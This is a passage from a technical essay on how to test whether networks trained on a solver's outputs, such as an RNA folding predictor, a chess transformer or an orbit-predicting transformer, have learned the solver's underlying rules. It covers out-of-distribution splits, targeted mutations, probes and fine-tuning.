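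Leaving out families also keeps many other features of the data the same. The six possible pairs (counting G–C and C–G separately) can form only 21 stacks, all of which must occur many times in 410,408 training sequences. No test strand is longer than the longest training strands, and the test strands average 79 bases, compared with 95 for the training strands. Franke and colleagues chose the test families at random, so the base composition of the test families should also be similar to that of the training families.

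A network trained on RNAfold's outputs should learn about stacks from one family and use them in another, so the shared stacks are not a flaw in the test. But much cruder rules also transfer. A network that just pairs the longest complementary stretches would do about as well on a new family as on an old one. It might do quite well on these data, because covariance models tend to produce complementary stretches, as does the design program that Flamm and colleagues used.

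Since RNAfold can label any sequence, researchers can leave out strands by length or composition instead of by family. They could train a student on strands of up to 100 bases and test it on strands of 150 to 200, or leave all strands rich in G and C out of training and test it on those. RNAfold's rule would stay the same, but a student that had adapted to the typical length or composition of its training data would probably do worse on the strands left out.

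### How much 30 families can show

The test set for RNAformer contains 3,344 sequences from only 30 families. Two members of a family often have similar helices and loops, so the network may well succeed or fail on both. If it succeeds or fails on whole families, the effective sample size is 30.

Imagine that RNAformer had succeeded on all 30, by whatever standard one sets for a family. With 95% confidence, the share of families on which it fails would then be at most

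$$1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%.$$

Even if the network succeeded on all 30 families, its true failure rate could therefore be nearly one family in ten. With one failure among the 30, the upper limit on that rate rises to about 15%. If all 3,344 sequences were independent and the network had solved every one, the limit would be about 0.09%.

The right sample size probably lies somewhere between 30 and 3,344. Let ρ be the correlation between failures on two members of the same family, and m the average number of test sequences per family, here 111. The N sequences are then worth about

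$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 gives about 280, and a correlation of 0.5 gives about 60. If most errors are near-ties between structures, ρ may be low, because small differences between relatives decide which structure wins. If the network instead mishandles a loop that all members of a family share, ρ will be high.

The published results don't settle this, because they give only averages over the whole test set. RNAformer's solved fraction of 83.5% could mean that it solves about five-sixths of every family. If the families are equal in size, it could also mean that it solves nearly everything in 25 families and nothing in the other five. In that case, a user with a new family would need to know which group it resembled. Szikszai and colleagues recommended in 2022 that researchers always report results by family. Doing so for RNAformer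 would only require regrouping the existing predictions.

### Copying RNAfold and predicting natural folds

A student can agree with the solver on a new family but fail to predict that family's natural structures, or the reverse. Researchers often treat these two questions as one.

A perfect copy of RNAstructure, for example, would score only 0.43 on natural tmRNAs, as RNAstructure itself does.

RiNALMo is the opposite case, although it was trained on natural structures rather than a solver's outputs. Penić and colleagues left the tmRNA family out of training and measured an F1 of 0.80 on it. If two predictions and the true structure all have the same number of pairs, and the predictions have F1 scores of r and s, their agreement with each other is at most 1 − |r − s|. RiNALMo's agreement with RNAstructure on tmRNA can therefore be no higher than about 0.63.

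The poor results on natural families do not predict how well a network trained on RNAfold's outputs will do, because the tasks differ. The 2022 networks trained on eight families, and their targets reflected factors that may not be predictable from the sequence, such as contacts with proteins. RNAformer trained on 3,796 families, with targets fully determined by the sequence.

To separate these differences, researchers could take the 3,865 RNAs from the 2022 study, replace the natural structures with RNAfold's predictions, and train the same networks on the same nine splits. If accuracy on the families left out of training stayed close to accuracy on the families included, the natural structures caused most of the earlier drop. If it still fell sharply, eight training families are too few even when a single rule produces all the structures.

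If a student matches RNAfold's answers on families left out of training, its score cannot come from having seen those families. Users can expect similar agreement on other families chosen in the same way, though 30 families allow only a rough estimate. The test does not show that the agreement extends to longer strands or to sequences with a different composition, or that the student minimises an energy.

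A clear failure shows that the student's predictions differ from RNAfold's on a whole class of RNAs. But the cause may be only a slight imprecision in the student's energies, if most members of the family have two structures with nearly equal energies.

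## Inputs chosen so that rival mechanisms give different answers

Suppose a student either runs something like the folding recurrence or follows a rule of thumb that gives RNAfold's answer on 95% of strands. On 1,000 strands, whether random or from new families, the two mechanisms would give different answers for only about 50. A tester who knows the rule can build a test entirely from strands where it fails. If a student running the recurrence would get 90% of these right and one following the rule would get 10%, each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of the recurrence by nine, and five independent right answers multiply them by about 59,000.

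This kind of test only counts against rival mechanisms that the tester has thought of. Researchers have run such tests on networks that parse sentences, play chess and predict protein structures. Apart from some tests of length, nobody appears to have run them on a network trained on RNAfold's outputs, so most of the folding tests below are proposals.

### Sentences with many possible parses

Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman (2023), in *Approximating CKY with Transformers*, trained networks to approximate CKY, the parsing counterpart of RNAfold's algorithm. A parse divides a sentence into nested phrases, each with a label such as "noun phrase". Their transformer separately labels each stretch of words or marks it as not a phrase. This takes time proportional to the square of the sentence's length, while CKY's time grows with the cube.

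The first tests compared the transformer on natural language with a strong parser that runs a simple form of CKY on top of the same pretrained language model. The transformer's F1 score was 95.6 on English, compared with the parser's 95.5, and 90.5 on Chinese, compared with 92.1. It was slightly ahead on Korean and slightly behind on German, and it ran about twice as fast. But human annotators supplied the correct parses in these datasets, so a network can predict them without finding the best-scoring parse under any grammar.

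Khalighinejad and colleagues generated three random grammars with 20 phrase categories each and 100, 400 or 800 rules for combining them. They drew sentences of up to 30 words from each grammar and used the CKY algorithm to find the most probable parse of each sentence. They trained networks from scratch on about 200,000 of these sentences and tested them on 2,000 new ones from the same grammar. More training data had stopped helping by that point, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the errors.

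With more rules per category, each sentence has more possible parses. The usual measure of this ambiguity is the entropy H of the parses given the sentence. An entropy of H means that the parse is as uncertain as a choice among e^H equally likely ones, and e^H is about 1.4 for the smallest grammar, 54 for the middle one and 17,000 for the largest.

| | 100 rules | 400 rules | 800 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
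| Ambiguity (H) | 0.35 | 3.99 | 9.74 |
| F1, plain transformer | 98.3 | 87.9 | 74.8 |
| F1, shared layers | 98.6 | 89.9 | 79.9 |
| F1, shared layers and gradient decoding | 99.1 | 91.1 | 81.8 |
| Shortfall in log-probability per rule, plain transformer | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Same, shared layers and gradient decoding | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

Both modifications make the network resemble CKY more closely. With shared layers, it applies one set of weights repeatedly, much as RNAformer does when it recycles its blocks. Gradient decoding is based on how CKY's best total responds to changes in phrase scores. Raising one phrase's score by a tiny amount raises the best total by the same amount if the phrase is in the best parse, and otherwise leaves the total unchanged. The gradient of the best total is therefore 1 for phrases in the parse and 0 for all others. The modified network computes a single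 score for the sentence, takes the gradient of that score with respect to its internal activity for each word, and uses those gradients to label the phrases.

Khalighinejad and colleagues conclude from the decline in F1 that the transformers are probably not running anything like CKY. The decline alone is weak evidence, because a more ambiguous grammar is harder for any approximate method. A network that ran CKY with slightly wrong rule weights would also lose accuracy as more parses had scores close to that of the best one.

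The shortfall in log-probability is more informative, because it measures how much less probable the network's parse is than CKY's under the grammar. An average sentence has 18 words and needs 17 rules that combine two phrases. At 0.45 per rule, the total shortfall is at least 7.6, so CKY's parse is typically about 2,000 times as probable as the plain transformer's. With gaps this large, a network running CKY would make these errors only if its weights were badly wrong, even though each of the 800 rules occurs about 4,000 times on average in the training parses.

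Part of the shortfall may come from the output format. Because the network labels each stretch separately, its labels can combine in ways that the grammar forbids. The scoring gives each forbidden rule a probability of about 10⁻⁵, which lowers the log-probability by 11.5, so roughly one forbidden rule per sentence could account for the whole average shortfall. The folding networks that gave one base two partners made a similar error. Such errors count against the claim that the complete network runs CKY, but an earlier layer could still compute something similar, and the last step could then corrupt the result.

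The improvement from sharing layers and decoding from gradients also suggests that the plain transformer was not already doing something equivalent. But Khalighinejad and colleagues tested only one grammar of each size, and they acknowledge that other architectures or training losses might do much better. They could learn more from the same networks by sorting one grammar's sentences by the gap between the best and second-best parse, which corresponds to the energy gap in folding.

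### Chess positions unlike those in training

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's preferred move, using positions collected by Ruoss and colleagues. Before training, they removed the 0.43% of positions in which a promoted pawn had given a player an extra piece of some type, such as a second queen, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on such positions and on stranger ones.

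| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Boards with 3–15 white knights and 2–4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

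The network's moves were nearly always legal. On the puzzles with promoted pieces, it made only four illegal moves. All four moved a pinned piece, which is illegal because it exposes the king. The network handled 338 other positions with pinned pieces correctly.

The quality of its moves is harder to judge. Each puzzle has only one good move, so the two sets of puzzles make a fair comparison, and the network's score was less than three percentage points lower on those with promoted pieces. In other positions, a player with an extra queen may have many winning moves, so choosing a different one from Stockfish isn't necessarily a mistake. The drop from 56.3% to 30.5% may therefore exaggerate the loss of skill. The top-ten figure for shuffled starting positions understates the loss. According to Mészáros and colleagues, both Stockfish and the network consider only about 12 moves there, so a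 random choice among those would fall in the top ten 83% of the time.

Complete games avoid the problem of equally good moves. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six players in standard chess, 115 rating points above the version at level 2. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, it came fifth, 124 points below the same version, although full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. It came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. Even so, it won 31 of its 250 Horde games as White and, going by the table of wins, about 45 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 for Black, which is the total for both colours.)

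The network played humans and other programs on the website Lichess, where its rating was about the same in Chess960 (1571) as in standard chess (1550). Mészáros and colleagues suspect that people also rely on memorised openings and so lose some strength in Chess960, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position.

They infer that the network has learned the rules as separate parts that it can recombine, and that it captures more structure than "mere statistical pattern matching" would. They also conclude that its ability to adapt its strategy is limited. The first conclusion is reasonable for how pieces move, but whether a move is legal depends mainly on one piece and the squares in its path. A network can learn that without learning to search, just as the folding network of Flamm and colleagues almost never paired incompatible bases but often predicted the wrong fold.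 The tournament results are more direct evidence about search. If the network had copied Stockfish's search, it should have lost few points relative to Stockfish when the pieces started on different squares, but it lost about 240 relative to level 2.

### Changing one base

RNA folding allows a cleaner test because a single substitution can make the solver and a rule of thumb give different answers. In the University of Rochester's *hairpin example 1*, a hairpin with four pairs and a loop of six bases has an energy of −1.4 kcal/mol. If the loop is all As, the strand is CACAAAAAAAUGUG. Its three stacks contribute −2.11, −2.24 and −2.11, starting the loop adds 5.4, the two As next to the closing pair contribute −0.8, and ending the helix in an A–U pair adds 0.45.

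Replacing the C at position 3 with a U leaves all four pairs possible, because U can also pair with the G opposite. But the two stacks next to the change weaken from −2.24 and −2.11 to about −1.36 and −1.00, which raises the total to +0.6. The minimum free energy structure is now the unpaired strand. A student that pairs the longest complementary stretches would still predict the hairpin.

| Change to the strand | Energy of the hairpin (kcal/mol) | Solver's answer | "Pair complementary stretches" |
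|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.4 | hairpin | hairpin |
| A to C at position 7, inside the loop | −1.4 | hairpin | hairpin |
| C to G at position 3 and G to C at position 12 | −1.5 | hairpin | hairpin |
| C to U at position 3 | +0.6 | unpaired | hairpin |

The two differ only in the last row. The change inside the loop has no effect because, under the Nearest Neighbor Database's rule, the energy of an ordinary hairpin loop depends on its length and the bases next to the closing pair.

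To run this test on a large scale, a tester would make every possible substitution in a set of strands and compare the pairs the student gains and loses with those RNAfold gains and loses. Substitutions that leave RNAfold's structure unchanged need a separate score, because a student that never changed its answer would get all of those right. *RNAmute* (Churkin and Barash, 2006) describes a program that already handles the solver's half of the test by refolding every single-base mutant with the ViennaRNA package. It also sorts the mutants by how much their structure changes. A 100-base strand has 300 such mutants, so refolding them all takes little computation.

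For a student trained on pair probabilities, the comparison should cover all structures, not just the most stable one. *RNAsnp* does this for natural mutations by comparing the distribution of structures before and after the change.

There are also faster exact methods. Asai (2026), in *From Derivatives to Exact Sequence Substitution Effects in Dynamic Programming*, explains why a simple derivative is not one of them for RNA. In some simpler models, each base affects only one factor in the weight of any structure. Multiplying the derivative by the size of the change then gives the exact effect on Z, the sum of the weights of all structures. In the nearest-neighbour model, position 3 of the example belongs to two stacks at once. If their Boltzmann factors are s₁ and s₂, and the substitution changes them by Δ₁ and Δ₂, their product changes by

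$$(s_1+\Delta_1)(s_2+\Delta_2) - s_1 s_2 = s_1\Delta_2 + s_2\Delta_1 + \Delta_1\Delta_2.$$

A derivative gives only the first two terms. With the energies above, they imply that the hairpin's weight falls by 160%, which is impossible because a weight cannot be negative. The weight actually falls by 96%.

An earlier program, Rchange, gets the exact answer by replacing all the affected factors together and reusing the stored sums for the intervals inside and outside the affected part. If pairs can span at most W bases, it evaluates every single-base substitution in a strand of n bases in time proportional to nW², the same order as folding the strand once. Asai checked the mathematics numerically on a simplified RNA grammar, without the full energy table, so it would be sensible to also refold a sample of mutants directly.

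The same caution applies to the student. Grigorashvili and colleagues used gradients to estimate which bases mattered to their network, PredPair, and found that the most important ones lay near the base in question and near its partner. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in the numbers that encode a base, which may differ from the effect of replacing the base. Running the student on the mutated strand measures the effect of replacement directly.

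Similar tests show that networks that predict protein structures accurately can respond weakly to mutations. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, made deliberately disruptive substitutions in 200 proteins. After they replaced 40% of the amino acids, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold, on average, for single-chain proteins. ESMFold, a network that does not compare a protein with related ones, changed its predictions after far fewer substitutions.

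In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025), Masters, Mahmoud and Lill altered the sites where small molecules bind to proteins. One alteration filled the site with bulky amino acids that should push the molecule out. Of the molecules AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly, more than half stayed in the same position after each alteration.

Both results suggest that AlphaFold 3 relies heavily on patterns that survive the mutations. However, AlphaFold 3 was trained on natural structures, and neither group had a solver that could compute the right answer for every mutant, so they had to judge from chemistry and known experiments how far the structures should have changed. For a network trained on RNAfold's outputs, running RNAfold on each mutant would give the exact structure the network should predict.

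### Nearly tied structures

A second proposed test uses strands with two very different structures of almost equal energy. The University of Vienna's *RNAsubopt*, a companion program to RNAfold, lists every structure within a chosen energy range above the minimum. The second structure on the list often differs from the first by only one pair at the end of a helix, so the tester should look for the lowest-energy structure that shares few pairs with the first.

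A student with good energies should change its prediction when the energy order of two such structures changes. Suppose structure A has an energy of −5.0 kcal/mol and structure B −4.2, and the tester makes a series of strands in which base changes weaken A in small steps without affecting B. RNAfold switches to B when the changes have weakened A by 0.8 kcal/mol. If the student switches at 1.1, its implicit energy difference is wrong by 0.3. A student that predicts whichever structure has the longer helix, here A, would not switch until a substitution made one of A's pairs impossible.

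Inputs where two structures have nearly equal energies mainly test whether the network has learned the energies. A test of the search needs inputs where the solver's structure wins by a wide margin but would be missed by picking the strongest helix first. This happens when one strong helix blocks two weaker helices that together have a lower energy. Small errors in the energies could not explain a failure on such an input.

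In *Kirigami*, Harary and Zhang report a related analysis of their network, which was trained on natural structures from bpRNA. For 1,305 RNAs, they correlated the difference in energy between the predicted and true structures with the accuracy of the prediction. The correlation was 0.53 for RNAfold, but only 0.25 for Kirigami and 0.27 to 0.29 for two other networks, SPOT-RNA and UFold.

Harary and Zhang considered whether such networks outperform RNAfold because they learn more accurate energies for RNA structures than the standard tables give. They conclude that thermodynamic accuracy cannot in general explain the networks' success, and leave open what the networks have learned.

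The lower correlations are weak evidence on that question. RNAfold looks for the lowest-energy structure, so its errors almost always make the structure too stable, and a larger difference tends to mean a worse prediction. A network's structures can be too stable or too unstable, and if both kinds are inaccurate, the two trends partly cancel in a single correlation. The absolute differences would have been a better measure. The test RNAs also came from many of the same families as the training data, so the network could have predicted structures with realistic energies by recognising the family.

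The analysis would be easier to interpret for a student trained on RNAfold's outputs. No legal structure can be more stable than RNAfold's, so the differences would all have the same sign.

### Longer strands

Length is the only test that researchers have already tried on networks trained on a folding solver's outputs. Flamm and colleagues found that their networks predicted far too many pairs on long strands. Khalighinejad and colleagues did not test longer sentences, partly because their transformers already did poorly on new sentences of the lengths used in training.

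*GoForth* (2026) reports a length test for the reverse task, in which a network receives a structure and designs a sequence that should fold into it. The training structures had at most 310 bases. On targets of 400 to 1,000 bases, the designed sequences recovered few of the exact base pairs but kept some of the overall shape. A network trained on a folding solver's outputs might fail in the same way, which is a reason to score individual pairs as well as overall shape.

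Longer strands usually contain more competing structures, so a lower score on them does not show that length caused the errors. Joining two strands that the student folds correctly would help to separate the causes. If RNAfold's best structure for the joined strand is the two original folds side by side, the correct pairs are the same as before. An error would then come from the greater length, the new positions or the extra candidate pairs between the halves. Comparing joined strands that have few of these extra candidates with ones that have many would help to show whether the candidates cause the errors.

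### A different temperature or energy table

RNAfold can also fold the same strand under different conditions. The University of Vienna's manual describes an option that rescales the energies to another temperature, and users can also change individual parameters. If the energy penalty for starting a loop of six bases were 7.4 kcal/mol instead of 5.4, the 14-base hairpin above would have an energy of +0.6 kcal/mol and RNAfold would leave the strand unpaired.

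A student like RNAformer cannot respond to this change, however well it has learned the original model, because its only input is the sequence. It receives the same 14 letters whatever the loop's energy penalty is, so it predicts the same hairpin. Failing this test is therefore not evidence about its internal mechanism.

The test is fair only if the student receives the parameters along with the sequence. Khalighinejad and colleagues call this an important challenge for parsing networks, since CKY also takes both the sentence and the rule weights. Nobody appears to have built such a student for folding, but the design is simple. If only the temperature varies, the input needs one extra number. To supply the whole model, each cell (i, j) of the grid could receive the energy of stacking the pair i–j on its inner neighbour, along with the energies of the loops that i–j could close.

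Each training example should use a different energy table, with RNAfold supplying the right structure under that table. Then the student could not succeed by storing one fixed set of energies in its weights. Krueger and colleagues already calculate a structure's energy as an explicit function of the parameters, so their method could also show how pair probabilities should change when any one parameter changes slightly.

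The test would use energy tables absent from training, including some that change only a single stack or loop penalty. If the student responded only to general shifts, such as a higher temperature that weakens all helices, it might have learned to predict fewer pairs without using the separate energies. If it had every relevant energy in its input and still chose the wrong structure by a wide margin, the fault would probably be in how it combines and compares those energies.

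## Networks that predict orbits accurately with and without Newton's law

Another way to test whether a student network has learned the solver's model is to retrain it on a related quantity. If a folding network computes something like RNAfold's energies while predicting a fold, it should need only a few labelled examples to learn to output them. Nobody appears to have tried this on a network trained on RNAfold's folds. Researchers have tried it on networks that predict planetary orbits, and they disagree about what the results mean.

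Orbits suit this test because two very different procedures give the same correct predictions. One calculates forces and the other fits an ellipse.

### Two ways to continue an orbit

Under Newton's law of gravitation, a star of mass M accelerates a planet towards itself by GM/|r|², where r is the planet's position measured from the star and G is a constant. If the recorded positions are a short time Δt apart, the next one is approximately

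$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,r_t}{|r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the third bends it towards the star. For example, in units where GM = 1, a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.9801, −0.1987) to (1, 0) in 0.2 time units. The formula predicts that after another 0.2 time units it will be at (0.9799, 0.1987). The exact position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

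Johannes Kepler described the same orbits decades before Newton, without a force law. The planet follows an ellipse with the star at one focus. Let a be half the ellipse's long axis, e its eccentricity (0 for a circle, close to 1 for a very elongated orbit) and T the period. The position at time t after the closest approach comes from solving Kepler's equation for an angle E:

$$E - e\sin E = \frac{2\pi t}{T}, \qquad x = a(\cos E - e), \qquad y = a\sqrt{1-e^2}\,\sin E.$$

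This procedure needs enough earlier positions to work out the ellipse, but it never calculates a force. For a single planet and star, it computes the same function as the procedure that uses Newton's law, by a different mechanism. Their predictions differ only if something else acts on the planet, such as a second star. The procedure that uses Newton's law then adds another force, but a fixed ellipse no longer describes the path.

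Different force laws can also produce the same orbit. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare Newton's law with a force that grows in proportion to distance. Both can keep a planet on the same circle at the same speed, so even a perfect recording of any length fits both. They predict different accelerations if the planet is released from rest at twice the radius. In units where both accelerations are 1 on the circle, the planet starts with an acceleration of 1/4 under Newton's law and 2 under the other. Elongated orbits would also distinguish these two force laws, but they cannot distinguish Newton's law from a rule that traces the same ellipse with the correct timing.

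### An accurate predictor of orbits

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences containing 20 billion tokens, one for each coordinate. Each sequence followed a star and up to ten planets, with positions recorded every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and the network learned to predict the next bins.

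On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning that they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets move little between recordings. The published errors imply that repeating a planet's previous position would account for about 99.8% of the variance around each orbit's average position. Comparing the errors gives better evidence. The network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, and still about 1,000 times smaller when both predicted 100 steps ahead.

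Vafa and colleagues describe the orbits as simulations of Newton's laws, but their appendix states that they obtained each trajectory by solving Kepler's equation, so the solver may not have used Newton's law. Both methods give the same positions. If the solver used Kepler's equation, though, a network that fitted ellipses would be closer to the program that generated its training data than a network that calculated forces.

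### The inductive bias probe

To find out whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, Vafa and colleagues developed the *inductive bias probe*, which measures how a network extrapolates from very few examples. It has four steps:

1. Choose the state that the network is supposed to have learned. For a planet and its star, this is six numbers: two for their relative position, two for their relative velocity and one for each mass.
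2. Generate many small data sets in which the target value depends only on the state, but in a different way each time.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each data set, which means continuing its training on the new task.
4. Compare how the copies extrapolate to new inputs with how an *oracle* does, a simple model that receives the true state directly.

The idea is easiest to see in a toy problem from the same study. A marker moves along a line of five positions, and the network reads a sequence of moves (left, right or stay). The state is the marker's final position. Each small data set gives every position a random label, 0 or 1. If the network extrapolates from the state, it should give the same label to any two sequences that end at position 3, even if only one of them was in the data set.

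Write φ(x) for the state of input x, and m_D(x) for the prediction after fine-tuning on data set D. The probe's two scores are the inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB) and towards distinguishing state (D-IB):

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x) = \varphi(x')\big],$$
$$\text{D-IB} = \Pr\big[m_D(x) \neq m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x) \neq \varphi(x')\big].$$

Both scores are needed, because a network that gave every input the same label would score perfectly for respecting state without distinguishing any states. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Their transformer always predicted a legal next move on the five-position line, but scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

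For orbits, the state is continuous, so they compared distances between predictions instead of counting matches. They made 100 data sets of 100 examples, with each target a weighted sum of the six state numbers. For every pair of test inputs, they measured the average distance between the fine-tuned networks' predictions and did the same for the oracle. The two distances would rise together if the network extrapolated from the Newtonian state, but they did not. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

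### Five formulas for gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. In one test they gave it 1% of the true force vectors for the eight planets of our solar system. It predicted the remaining vectors poorly, while an oracle that averaged the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar states did well.

In a larger test, the network learned to predict the strength of the force from about 9,000 simulated systems. Vafa and colleagues then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of the network's predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and star and r is the distance between them.

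| Sample | Formula fitted to the network's force predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all. The same search recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions every time.

The table is good evidence that the network's force predictions are far from Newton's law, but I think Vafa and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. According to their appendix, the five samples were drawn at random from the predictions of one fine-tuned network, and a network with fixed weights computes a single function. If no short formula fits that function, the search can return a different bad formula for each sample.

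The task was also difficult because a light planet's positions give almost no information about its mass. A planet twice as heavy is pulled with twice the force and follows the same path. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by labelling two points in every test sequence. They also repeated the study with pairs of similarly heavy bodies, whose masses can be inferred from their motions. The extrapolation was still poor, and the recovered formula was m₁/exp(r), which falls with distance but is not Newton's law.

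### A more accurate network with less readable forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this failure. They started with the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released, which stores a separate list of 768 numbers for each of the 7,000 bins. These numbers start out random, so at first they don't show which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues found the weighted sum of the 768 numbers that best predicts each bin's true coordinate. The R² of this prediction was only about 0.86, which leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun.

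They argue that a network without a good map of space cannot work out distances, and so cannot calculate gravity. In smaller experiments on a one-dimensional wave, the map improved with more training data and with fewer bins. A poor map can't be the full explanation, though. They examined only the input layer, and later layers must represent positions much better, or the network could not predict orbits so accurately.

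Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on coordinates without bins. They produced the orbits by integrating Newton's law step by step, always with GM = 1, so in this case the solver did calculate forces. Adding noise to the input positions during training kept small errors from building up and sending the predicted planets into the star or far away from it.

In the most informative experiment, Liu and colleagues varied how many earlier positions the network could use. For each network, they checked how well weighted sums of its internal activations could recover the force on the planet and, separately, the ellipse of its orbit. They described the ellipse by the lengths of its two half-axes and by the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points along the long axis and is longer for more elongated orbits.

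| | 2 earlier positions | 100 earlier positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force (R²) | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse (R²) | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Prediction error | higher | lower |

Between these two context lengths, longer contexts made the ellipse steadily easier to read from the network and the force harder. In principle, both networks had enough information to compute the force and the ellipse, because with GM fixed, the current position determines the force and two exact positions determine the whole ellipse.

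The network with 100 positions predicted more accurately than the other network, even though its activations encoded the force less well. There was therefore less evidence that the more accurate network had learned Newton's law, which the solver used. Franke and colleagues, by contrast, treated rising accuracy as a sign that RNAformer had learned the underlying model.

The reason is probably that fitting an ellipse to many positions averages out their errors. The force procedure extrapolates from only the last two positions, so it does not average out errors in this way. If each of those positions is off by 0.01, in independent directions, extending the line through them puts the next position off by about 0.022. Ten steps ahead, the error is roughly 0.15, ignoring gravity's effect on the error.

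The more accurate network had more input, so the experiment does not show that fitting ellipses is the better method for a given input. But a person who saw only the error rates would still wrongly pick it as the more Newtonian one. A more serious limitation is that the network need not use the quantities that can be read from it. Liu and colleagues did not change the readable force inside the network to see whether the predicted orbit changed with it.

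Testing the networks on altered inputs could also help. Suppose the simulator gives the planet a sudden push halfway through the sequence. A force calculation can predict the new orbit from just two positions after the push. A network that fits one ellipse to all 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one, and its predictions should improve only as the old positions drop out of its context. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar situations.

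Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, found a related mismatch between forecast accuracy and conservation of angular momentum, without looking inside their networks. They trained several versions of a transformer similar to Vafa and colleagues'. Adding a module that works from the distances and relative motions of the bodies cut the average squared error of long forecasts from 0.203 to 0.063 AU². But the planets' angular momentum, which stays constant on a true orbit, drifted more, by 0.61 instead of 0.45 on their scale. Each figure averages only three training runs, and the larger drift varied considerably between runs. We also can't infer from drift which procedure a network uses, because a network could conserve angular momentum without Newton's law by moving each planet along an ellipse with the right timing.

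In a more extreme example from *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026), the generated trajectories approximated the true motion, but their energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as that of the simulator's trajectories. The ratio is so large partly because the simulator's energy presumably hardly varies.

### Whether retraining destroys what it measures

Fine-tuning changes the network, so a poor result afterwards may not describe the original network. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) make this objection to the inductive bias probe in *The Observer Effect in World Models*. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size and tried several ways of extracting the force from it. The least invasive was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and leaves the network unchanged.

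| Method | Correlation with true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |
| Weighted sum of the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65.2% |

Full fine-tuning greatly changed the activations in the deeper layers. Speed and distance from the star became harder to read from the most heavily modified units, but mass did not. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun. They conclude that the original network encoded the physics and that fine-tuning overwrote it.

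Retraining can also overstate what a network had already learned. In a simulation of an exploding star, none of the networks had learned to predict the explosion well, and a linear probe for its energy failed, with an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, but the network acquired that knowledge during the test.

A failure after fine-tuning does not prove that the network never represented forces, but the evidence that it had learned Newton's law is much weaker than the evidence that it represented forces. An error of 24.5% is large for an exact law. Symbolic regression on the linear probe's output gave several candidate formulas. Internò and colleagues highlight one that combines 0.1/r² with a sine term that they regard as noise. Another candidate, 1/(1/r + 1.16), describes a force that grows with distance.

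The comparison may also have been uneven, because the linear probe learned from 10,000 examples drawn from the varied pretraining data, while the fine-tuning data came from the narrow set. Some of the difference between 0.91 and 0.05 could therefore be due to the data rather than the method. Training the linear probe on the narrow set, or fine-tuning on the varied one, would separate the two effects.

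Recovering a quantity from a network with a probe also does not show that the network uses it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, gave a model of a simulated cart and pole the exact state but added errors to its rule for the next state. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the model's predictions and its control of the cart got worse. Probes also need control experiments, because *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) reports that even untrained networks can give readouts strongly correlated with energy.

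Vafa and colleagues can also reply that they were asking a different question, which was what a network tends to learn when someone adapts it to a new task. If fitting a few force labels erases the network's information about distance instead of using it, the network is a poor starting point for learning about forces, whatever it encoded beforehand. I find this reply convincing for users who plan to adapt a network, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the network had learned no physics.

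### Failing to transfer is not the same as not knowing

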